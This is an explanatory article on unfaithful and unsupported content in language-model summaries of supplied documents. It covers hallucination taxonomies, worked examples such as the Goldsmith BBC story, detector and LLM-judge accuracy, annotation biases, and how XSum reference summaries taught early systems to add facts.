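# Unfaithful summaries and unsupported additions when language models write from a given document

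## What does it mean for a text to be faithful to its source?

In document-grounded generation, a language model writes a summary, an answer or a report that should be based on a document the user has supplied. People now produce news digests, meeting minutes, clinical notes and literature reviews this way. The output is faithful if a reader can find every claim in the source or infer it from there. Even with the whole document in its input, a model may contradict it, add to it, or state a finding more firmly than the original did. Researchers call such failures hallucinations, though that word now has other meanings too.

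A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its prompt contains the document and an instruction to summarize it. From the prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the process until the text ends. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, write the state at step $t$ as $s_t = (y_{<t}, x)$, where $x$ is the source and $y_{<t}$ the tokens already produced. The model draws on the document through self-attention, which Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe as a mechanism by which each token weighs and gathers information from the other tokens in the input. But the probabilities also depend on the model's own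 earlier words and on what it learned in training, and no step in this process compares the finished sentence with the document.

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content into new words, and most of what language models write is abstractive. Even a copied sentence can change meaning when it loses its context. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a paper on judging summaries, calls this error "decontextualization". Rewording creates many more chances for error because the model has to choose each word itself.

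### Faithful and factual

A text is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of machine summaries with human error labels, gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. The statement "water is odorless" would be factual but unfaithful to that passage, while a summary that repeats the passage's claim would be faithful but false.

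Readers sometimes need a text to repeat what its source says even when the source is wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A system that extracts clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even where they conflict with medical knowledge, and a summarizer should report a controversial claim as written instead of quietly correcting it. A doctor who reads the note needs to know what the patient said, and if the software changes it, the doctor loses that evidence without knowing.

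The word "hallucination" has blurred this distinction because its meaning has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarization researchers then used it for any text that the input document does not support. Later, as models came to answer questions without a document, it came to mean fluent false statements in general, and according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) the field still has no consensus definition. Liu and colleagues illustrate the confusion with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while someone who works on answering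 general-knowledge questions might not. The summarization meaning is the useful one for work on supplied documents, where a hallucination is any part of the output that the source does not support, whether or not it is true.

### The Goldsmith article

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in it. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

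Their main example is a BBC story about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had won his party's primary with 70% of 9,227 votes and would stand for mayor of London. The story also mentions his likely main rival, Sadiq Khan of the Labour party; the current mayor, Boris Johnson, who would step down the next year; and supporters of UKIP, an anti-EU party, whom Goldsmith hoped to win over. Five systems each wrote a one-sentence summary of the story.

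The oldest design, a network that can copy words from its input, produced a summary that described "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" as the newly elected mayor. Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article. The name probably came from Nigel Farage, UKIP's leader at the time. The article does mention the party, so making Goldsmith its leader is an intrinsic error by the same test. The claim that he was elected mayor is also intrinsic, because it turns a win in a primary into a win of the office.

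Another system got nearly everything right, including that Goldsmith had been chosen to stand in the election, but it called him a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination because the words all have a basis in the article, but nothing there confirms that he had run before. They give the same label to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from a third system, which assigned the office to the wrong politician and made Khan the subject of a story about Goldsmith.

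The fourth summary describes a Conservative MP called "Zac Goldwin" and his bid to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election. No Conservative MP had that name, so it is an extrinsic error, while the switch of party is an intrinsic one. The year is correct, but the article never gives it. It refers only to Johnson leaving "next year", so a reader would need the publication date to work out the year. "2016" is therefore an extrinsic hallucination that happens to be true, and the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary also included it.

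Only the fifth system stayed within the source: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." It left out his party, which the journalist had included. If the reader needed to know the party, this is an omission, which means that the summary lacks source content it needed. Unlike hallucination, omission depends on the summary's purpose, because every summary drops most of its source. A text can therefore be faithful in every sentence and still miss the main point. For this reason, *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024), a test of summaries of interviews and council meetings, scores completeness from 0 to 1, separately from factual consistency.

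The later *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) narrows intrinsic hallucination to content that contradicts the source, and defines extrinsic hallucination as content that the source can neither confirm nor refute. This changes how some cases are classified. Nothing in the Goldsmith article rules out an earlier candidacy, so "former London mayoral candidate" looks extrinsic under the survey's wording. It stays intrinsic, as Maynez and colleagues classified it, if the definition covers both misuse of the source and contradiction.

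A third label can apply alongside either of the other two. *FaithBench* calls a hallucination benign when world knowledge, common sense or simple reasoning supports it and a reader finds it acceptable or even welcome. The "2016" probably fits this label.

### Types of error

Knowing where the wrong material came from reveals little about what is wrong with it. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) presents a finer typology based on frame semantics, a linguistic theory in which a sentence describes an event through a predicate (usually the verb), its main participants, and circumstances such as time, place and modality. A summary can get any of these wrong, as well as the links between sentences, such as cause and order. It can also include statements that have no counterpart in the source. The examples below about vaccines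 and the FDA, the US drug regulator, come from Pagnoni and colleagues, and those about airlines and students come from Tang and colleagues.

| Error | In the source | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 | The FDA approved a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Wrong relation | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Wrong time or place | Approval in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014 | Approval in 2014 |
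| Wrong attribution | In the opinion of a speaker named Trippler, airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves | Airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves |
| Unsupported addition | Nothing about trials in China | China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Lost qualifier | A ruling could allow students who did not pass to graduate | A judge has allowed students who did not pass to potentially graduate |

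A summary can get attribution wrong in two ways. It can credit a statement to the wrong person, an error that *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) groups with mistaken pronouns and names. It can also leave out the speaker, as happened with Trippler. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) calls this "viewpoint distortion" and explains that if the speaker was mistaken, the summary presents the mistake as fact.

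The last row of the table shows how small a change can lose a qualifier. The summary still contains a hedge, "potentially", but it now applies to the graduating rather than the ruling. As a result, the summary states as fact a ruling that the source described only as a possibility.

These six types don't cover every error. One summary that Tang and colleagues examined gave the total of planned job cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 as 300,000 instead of 100,000. Another described a trial as about to "begin" when it was about to resume. The names for error types also aren't standard. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) collected at least fifteen from earlier papers, including "entity error", "noun phrase error" and "attribute error", which overlap.

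### Are true additions errors?

Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add correct information that its source doesn't contain, such as the "2016" in a sentence otherwise full of mistakes. Maynez and colleagues consider a hallucination acceptable if it makes for a better summary and is factual given the document and the relevant background knowledge. They point out that people also use background knowledge when they summarize. A good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to reflect what that audience knows.

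Cao and colleagues make the same argument using an article about asylum seekers. The article refers to a "Mr Juncker", and the machine summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name aren't in the article, but they are correct, and they help readers who don't follow European politics.

That argument depends on the additions being true, and the early evidence on this is mixed. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong. Cao and colleagues studied a different model and counted individual names, dates and numbers instead of whole summaries. They found 441 true additions and 421 that were false or that they could not verify. Newer models know more, so the share of true additions has probably risen, but a reader who has only the summary still can't tell whether an addition is true without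 looking it up.

The strict view is that the output should contain nothing from outside the source, and the instructions of widely used tests now include this rule. Vectara, which ranks models by how often their summaries hallucinate, says in its prompt: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a test of long answers based on documents, has instructions such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources", and the second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the restriction. Taken literally, Vectara's ban on inference is stricter than the ordinary definition of faithfulness. For example, if an article reported that the 2007 athletics championships were "also" awarded without a bidding process, the ban would stop a summarizer from concluding that the latest award was not the first of its kind.

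That last example comes from Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, who class the inference as supported and give the disputed additions a category of their own. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ outside knowledge, and $s$ a sentence of the summary, and let $\vDash$ stand for entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. Their main classes are then:

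- Supported: $D \vDash s$.
- Contradicting: $D \vDash \neg s$.
- Fabricated: $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $(E \cup D) \nvDash s$.
- Out-Dependent: $D \nvDash s$ but $(E \cup D) \vDash s$.

The scheme assumes that $D$ and $E$ do not conflict. It has to, because two texts that contradict each other jointly entail anything whatever.

Ding and colleagues sensibly exclude knowledge of the language from $E$, but the line between knowing a word and knowing a fact is not sharp. In one of their documents, the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary describes him as winning the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan reads that as a paraphrase, but anyone else needs to know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket. In another case, the source mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize and the summary refers to the 2014 prize. The original *FaithBench*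 annotators had all accepted this as consistent with the source. Ding and colleagues put about 9% of their 2,044 sentences in the Out-Dependent class, against about 15% that were contradicting or fabricated. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as errors would raise the total by more than half.

Which view is right depends on how the output will be used. The strict view is right when readers will treat the output as a record of the source, as with a clinical note, a contract summary or a digest of evidence, because they need to know what the document contains and may act on it. News digests for the general public and explanations for newcomers benefit more from background. Liu and colleagues propose that each task declare a "conflict policy", a rule for which source of information to follow when two disagree. Such a rule settles the Sherlock Holmes case but not "2016", which conflicts with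 nothing. To settle that case, the task must also specify whether to treat the document as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false, or only as reliable.

Even adding a title to a name can be hard to judge. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two, and a journalist who writes "President Obama" in the summary. Under the permissive view, this is acceptable if the events took place during Obama's presidency, from January 2009 to January 2017, but the article may give no way to check that. If the article uses only the surname, the summarizer must also be sure that it refers to Barack and not Michelle. Under the strict view, the summary must leave out the title, however obvious it seems.

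If a summary adds a person's title that the source does not use, the addition is a benign hallucination in a news digest, and objecting to it seems pedantic. In a summary of witness testimony it is an error, because the witness did not use the title and it may suggest a date for the events when that date is in dispute. Editors have long marked their additions with square brackets. Zahraei and colleagues allow something similar when they score summaries. A model may append an explicit disclaimer and still count as faithful if it reports the source's claim intact and keeps the disclaimer separate.

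## How are unfaithful statements counted, and can the counts be trusted?

Depending on the study, a hallucination rate is the share of words, claims, sentences or whole summaries that the source document doesn't support. Most researchers who count whole summaries call a summary unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. Longer summaries are therefore counted as unfaithful more often, even if their sentences are no worse.

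Suppose that each sentence has the same probability $p$ of being unsupported, whatever happens in the other sentences. A summary of $n$ sentences is then free of errors with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the probability that it contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$, the error rate per sentence, is 2%, about 6% of 3-sentence summaries contain an error, as do 18% of 10-sentence summaries and 33% of 20-sentence summaries. Errors also add up within a sentence, because a sentence usually makes several claims. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, split the summary sentences in TofuEval into single claims and got 4.7 per sentence on average. With that many claims, an error rate of 1% per claim becomes roughly 5% per sentence and 38% per 10-sentence summary.

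Real errors are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation. A confusing passage can cause errors in several sentences of one summary, and because a model continues from its own earlier words, one mistake can lead to another. For example, suppose 1,000 summaries of ten sentences each contain 200 unsupported sentences, which is again 2%. The formula gives 183 summaries with an error. The actual number is 200 (20%) if no summary has more than one unsupported sentence, but only 40 (4%) if each affected summary has five.

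Counting unsupported words instead of whole summaries can change the rate just as much. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) pools several collections of machine-written text in which people marked the unsupported words. One contains short summaries by early systems like those that garbled the Goldsmith story. Annotators marked 46.6% of the words in the average summary and at least one word in 91% of the summaries, and either figure is a correct hallucination rate for the collection.

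### Three kinds of automatic check

Comparing every summary with its source by hand is slow, so most published rates come from software. The oldest kind in common use is the entailment classifier, a model trained on labelled pairs of texts to estimate whether the first entails the second. Given the source and a summary sentence, it returns the probability that the source entails the sentence. If that probability falls below a threshold, often 0.5, the sentence counts as unsupported.

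Many of these classifiers were trained on short texts and perform poorly on whole documents. One remedy is to compare individual sentences in the summary with individual sentences in the source and combine the scores, an approach that Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, trace to a method called SummaC. But a correct claim that draws on several source sentences may then match none of them. If an article reported job cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 in three separate sentences, no single sentence would support the correct total of 100,000. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, add that entailment methods struggle with fine-grained errors and with the variety of errors that models make.

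A system can also get a perfect entailment score without summarizing anything. Every text entails itself, so copying the first sentence of the source is enough, however much that leaves out. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that, in their own rankings, a model that copied the article "would technically avoid hallucinations". A low hallucination rate therefore means little unless someone has also checked for omissions.

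The second approach is question answering. A model writes questions about the summary, such as "Who will contest the London mayoral election?" Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the software counts a mismatch as an error. This catches wrong names easily but misses errors the questions don't cover, such as lost qualifiers. In the earlier example about the judge, the model would answer "students who did not pass" from either text if asked who might graduate, so the method would miss that the summary had turned a possible ruling into a real one. The method also wrongly counts an error in the summary when the answering model makes a mistake or words the same answer in two ways.

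Most recent work uses an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted with the source, the summary and instructions. Atasoy and colleagues, for example, ask the judge for a reason and then for the shortest unsupported phrase, or "none". Other researchers have a model split the summary into claims and then have the judge check each claim separately. A judge can combine evidence from different parts of a document, and its instructions can specify whether true statements that the source doesn't support count as errors.

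The count then depends on those instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) showed this by comparing answers to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. One prompt told the judge to flag anything the reference did not support, and another told it to flag only contradictions and false claims. Human annotators had labelled factual errors, and for most combinations of judge and answering model, the second prompt agreed better with their labels and raised fewer false alarms. An entailment classifier can't be given such instructions, and it gives a low score to anything the reference does not support, even if the addition is true.

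Judges also miss some unsupported passages. Huang and Lane tested GPT-5-mini on texts from six kinds of task, in which people had marked 10,066 passages as unsupported. It found at least part of 75% of these passages. They then had GPT-5.4 sort the misses, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. The rest were mostly subtle errors such as overgeneralizations and unsupported details. The 64% is rough because a model did the sorting, but it suggests that the human labels need checking too.

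### FaithBench

*FaithBench*, whose benign label came up earlier, tests the detectors themselves. Its first version appeared in October 2024. The final version, published in 2025, has 750 summaries, one by each of ten models for each of 75 passages. To find hard passages, the researchers ran five detectors over summaries that Vectara had collected for its public ranking, and selected passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They reasoned that software could already find the obvious errors, so human effort should go to the harder cases.

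At least two annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, read each summary. They marked every suspect phrase as "benign", as "questionable" if readers might disagree about whether it was a hallucination, or as "unwanted" if it was a clear hallucination and not benign. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its phrases. Before the annotators discussed their differences, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. Afterwards, it reached 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower when the "benign" and "questionable" labels were included.

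Both the hallucination rates and the ranking of models depend on which labels are counted. In *FaithBench*, GPT-4o has a hallucination rate of 40% if only unwanted cases count, 53% if questionable cases are added, and 67% if benign cases are also included. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures are 48%, 61% and 83%, and it drops from joint third place to seventh because so many of its additions were benign. These rates don't describe ordinary summaries, because the passages were chosen to be difficult.

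The detectors of the time did badly, with balanced accuracy between 49% and 62%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that a detector catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 56% with a simple prompt, 52% when asked to reason step by step, and 62%, the best result, when it checked one claim at a time. By far the most common mistake for most detectors was passing an unwanted hallucination as consistent.

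The sampling explains part of this. When five detectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, some of them must be wrong, and several of the detectors tested had also been used to select the passages. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored between 80% and 85% on two other collections of summaries, compared with 63% to 66% on *FaithBench*.

Newer judges are better, though how much better depends on the test:

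- Tamber and colleagues measured 68.8% balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model. It rose to 84.0% when they showed the judge the other nine summaries of the same passage with their human labels, a method they call FaithJudge. They had left out the benign and questionable cases, so these scores are not comparable with the original 62%.
- Si and colleagues used 12 test sets from which earlier researchers had removed doubtful labels. They scored judges by macro-F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news, the scores were 62.3 and 87.9.
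- Huang and Lane tested seven detectors at finding the unsupported sentences in *FaithBench*. GPT-5-mini came first with an F1 of only 0.493 out of 1.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026. Training a detector for this task helps mainly on texts similar to its training data. One detector that Huang and Lane tested scored 0.835 at marking unsupported words in summaries from the collection it was trained on, but 0.323 on *FaithBench*.

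Even a fairly good judge can give a misleading rate when errors are rare. Let $r$ be the true share of unfaithful summaries, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $c$ the share of faithful summaries that it passes. The rate it reports will be

$$r s + (1-r)(1-c).$$

Given labelled examples, o3-mini-high caught 322 of 396 unwanted cases and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones, so $s$ is about 0.81 and $c$ about 0.87. If 5% of summaries were unfaithful, such a judge would flag 17% of all summaries, and if 10% were, it would flag 20%. Most of those flags would be false alarms, and a model that hallucinated twice as often as another would look only slightly worse. The distortion should be smaller on ordinary summaries, where judges make fewer mistakes, but small differences between good models still deserve suspicion.

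### Do people apply the strict rule?

All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. Si and colleagues cite an audit of the original versions of their test sets that found 9.1% of the examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. Atasoy and colleagues re-examined cases from two older sets of news summaries where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the human label did not all agree. When both models contradicted the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one set and 55 of 63 from the other. When the models had flagged an error in a summary that people had passed, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors and had read the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them.

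Zhang and colleagues suggest that people pass such summaries because checking every sentence is tiring. An annotator may instead form an overall impression and pass a summary that is mostly right, a habit that Zhang and colleagues call "averaging bias". Most test collections have one human label per summary, and their users assume that the annotator did check every sentence and failed the summary if any was unsupported.

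To test for it, they scored each sentence 1 if it was faithful and 0 if not. The strict rule corresponds to the minimum of these scores, and the lenient habit corresponds to something like their mean. In a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean. The collections had no sentence labels, so five open-weight models supplied them: Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

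Using models as stand-ins can bias the comparison between the minimum and the mean. One false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of a ten-sentence summary by only 0.1, so an error-prone judge could make the mean look like the better match even if every annotator had been strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a judge could err on up to 17.5% of sentences in one collection and 32.2% in another before this happened, and that any error rate below 50% was safe for the other two. They labelled 25 summaries from each collection by hand and found that the judges erred on 10% to 29% of sentences, below the limit in every case.

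Of the four collections, AggreFact-CNN contains news summaries, AggreFact-Other contains mostly answers to questions, and DiverSumm contains longer summaries of reports, papers, meetings and news. HaluEval pairs published news summaries with versions that ChatGPT wrote to contain errors. For the last two columns of the table, Zhang and colleagues checked up to 25 summaries per collection against the source, chosen from those labelled faithful in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

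| Collection | Examples | Judges for which the mean matched better | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences that proved unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The review confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, but the source said their manager was six games away from the title. Other flagged sentences were more trivial, such as a leftover link to more Manchester United news.

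The correlations for the mean and the minimum differed by at most 0.15, and often by almost nothing on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators may have followed the lenient rule despite a small gap. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed that rule.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The two collections with unanimous results are the least suited to the question. HaluEval's labels come from how the collection was built. No annotator judged its summaries, so averaging bias can't explain the pattern there. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sampled "sentences" were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge, leaving 28 usable ones. Also, for many labels in both AggreFact collections, annotators marked individual errors or sentences, and a formula was used afterwards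 to apply the strict rule.

The reliability check has gaps as well. Zhang and colleagues write that the judges' error rates stay below the limits even after allowing for sampling error, but the ranges they list extend past the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and for three on AggreFact-Other. Their calculation also assumes that sentences are independent. The review of passed summaries covered only 69, six of them from DiverSumm, and the paper's authors did the annotation. It shows that some summaries with positive labels contain real errors, but not how common these are, because the reviewers checked only cases where five models had already agreed there was a problem.

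A smaller follow-up gives better evidence. It used TofuEval and MSumBench, two collections in which people had labelled each sentence. Zhang and colleagues split the sentences into claims, and the mean matched the human labels better for all five judges on both collections. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had passed but all the judges had flagged, and confirmed an error in nine. One gave the number of a council resolution as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another reported unanimous support for a resolution when the source had only "the ayes have it".

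People do pass some summaries that contain small errors, whether or not averaging is the reason. Researchers rank detectors by their agreement with human labels, so a detector that flags the error in the resolution number scores lower than one that misses it.

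## Why did early news summarizers invent so much?

In the late 2010s, researchers usually built a news summarizer by training a neural network on hundreds of thousands of articles, each paired with a short text used as its reference summary. The pairs came from news websites, where the short texts served other purposes. In one of the two standard datasets, about three quarters of the reference summaries contained something that the article didn't support. Systems trained on that dataset made unsupported statements about as often.

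### Two datasets

CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two news sites with the bullet-point highlights that the sites print beside them. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a version with 287,226 training pairs, in which the average article has 781 tokens and the average set of highlights has 56. The highlights stay close to the article, and only about 17% of their words are new. Copying therefore scores very well on ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the reference. The first three sentences of the article scored higher than the best system that See and colleagues built.

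*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset designed so that copying would fail. BBC articles open with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues removed this sentence from 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017 and used it as the reference summary. A system had to produce that sentence, 23 words on average, from the remaining text. About 36% of the words in these references and 83% of the two-word sequences do not appear in the remaining text.

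But the introduction is part of the article, and the rest relies on it. In one XSum example, the introduction reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child when it made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The remaining text begins with the location of "the incident". Readers can still work out what happened from later sentences. Often, though, a journalist has no reason to repeat a first name, political party or date already given in the introduction. The reference then contains facts that are missing from the source, a mismatch known as reference divergence.

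Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, checked 200 article-summary pairs from each dataset by hand. Key names or facts in the summary were missing from the article in 54% of the XSum pairs and 18% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs. Few people had looked before, and the standard scores could not reveal the problem because they were calculated on the assumption that the reference summaries were correct. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) concluded that the evaluations of the time matched human judgment only weakly and did not test factual correctness.

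### The 2020 study

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from the XSum test set. For each article, they collected one summary from each of four systems, plus the journalist's own one-sentence summary. They left out a fifth system, based on an early GPT model, because its automatic scores were poor. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article, marked every unsupported passage, and labelled it as intrinsic or extrinsic, the error types described earlier. The table gives percentages of summaries, counting a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

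| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, which can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| Transformer that started from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
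| Journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not assessed |

Even the system built on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of general text, was faithful in only about a quarter of its summaries. These figures are conservative because they count a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators agreed. About 1,530 of the 2,000 machine summaries met that requirement, but Maynez and colleagues sent 1,869 to the next stage as containing some hallucination, apparently because marks from fewer annotators were enough for that stage.

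Three annotators then used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each unfaithful summary was true. The finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong comes from these judgments. Of the BERT system's summaries, 64.1% had an extrinsic hallucination and 6.6% had one but were true, so about one in ten summaries with an extrinsic hallucination was true. For the pointer-generator, it was about one in 29.

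A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, and a single false detail made the whole sentence false, even if its other additions were correct. This strict test is probably part of why the share of true additions was so much lower than in the count by Cao and colleagues.

Maynez and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could detect unfaithful summaries. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, ROUGE correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at only 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the version. A question-answering check correlated at only 0.04. For example, one garbled summary said that a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The software generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was the same in the article and the summary, so the question did not expose the error. An entailment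 classifier reached 0.43, although it was trained on pairs of single sentences.

They then used the classifier to choose, for each article, whichever of the four machine summaries the article was most likely to entail. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, for the BERT system alone, to 31.5%. Further training the classifier on the annotators' labels raised it only to 31.7%. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the reference summary, fell from 38.4 to 35.9 with the first classifier. Some of that drop is expected when the references contain unsupported facts, because a summary that omits those facts shares fewer words with the references. Choosing among the four summaries could not help much more, because all four systems had learned from the same references.

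### How the references taught systems to add facts

In the table, the journalists' sentences have almost the same total as the systems, 76.9% against 73% to 79%. The training objective explains why that is unlikely to be a coincidence. Let $x$ be the article and $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_T$ the words of the reference. In the standard setup, which See and colleagues describe, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

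$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x).$$

This is the same as maximizing the average log-probability of the reference. That probability is conditioned on the article, but no term measures whether the article supports the word the model is learning to predict.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, followed this process on an XSum article about a suspect package at a Belfast office. The article mentions an "Alliance" politician. The reference summary contains the word "Party", presumably from "Alliance Party", which they class as unsupported by the article. If the model gives "Party" a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6 to the sum in the loss, but at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7, so training pushes the probability up. The model can't reduce the loss by leaving the word out, because the formula scores every word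 of the reference.

In this case the lesson is harmless because the party exists. But over 200,000 training examples, the model learns that an introduction usually includes details of this kind, whether or not the article provides them. The journalist knew the missing first name or year, but the model can only supply one that is common in similar stories, and it will often be wrong. If the model imitated the references perfectly, it would add unsupported details about as often as the journalists did.

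Goyal and colleagues observed this habit developing during training. Their model learned to predict "package", which is in the article, early and with high confidence, and "Party" only later. They also saved summarizers at ten points during training and used a classifier to estimate the share of unfaithful summary sentences. On XSum, that share rose gradually even though the amount of rewording had levelled off early, so more paraphrasing alone does not explain the later errors. *FactPEGASUS* (2022), a paper on a summarizer designed to avoid these errors, likewise argues that a pretrained model picks up XSum's hallucinations when trained on it and can lose the factual behavior it had before.

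A comparison of the two datasets supports the same conclusion. Pagnoni and colleagues had people label summaries from both and found factual errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones, even though the XSum summaries were only one sentence long. The pointer-generator made errors in over 96% of its XSum summaries and 26% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of the references, because systems can also copy whole sentences on CNN/DailyMail.

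If the reference summaries were the problem, better ones should help. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) reports that filtering out inconsistent references improved nearly every aspect of quality. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) found that small summarizers trained on better references could match large language models. But a language model judged that comparison, and when human experts compared summaries, their average agreement was only 0.044, close to chance.

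### Errors that the references do not explain

Intrinsic errors, by contrast, appeared in only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences but in 17% to 20% of the machine summaries. Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' poor grasp of the document as a whole. The references were also not the only influence on faithfulness. The two Transformers in their table had the same design and trained on the same pairs, but the one that started from BERT was faithful more often, by about six percentage points.

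See and colleagues give an example of such errors from CNN/DailyMail. In the article, Muhammadu Buhari, Nigeria's newly elected president, promises to fight corruption across the country and to curb violence in the northeast. He is confident that his administration can thwart criminals and others who contribute to the country's instability. A basic network wrote that the administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The pointer-generator, whose summary See and colleagues describe as accurate, wrote that Buhari planned to fight corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria", joining the beginning of one promise to the end of another. Almost every word came from the article, so a copying mechanism could not prevent the error.

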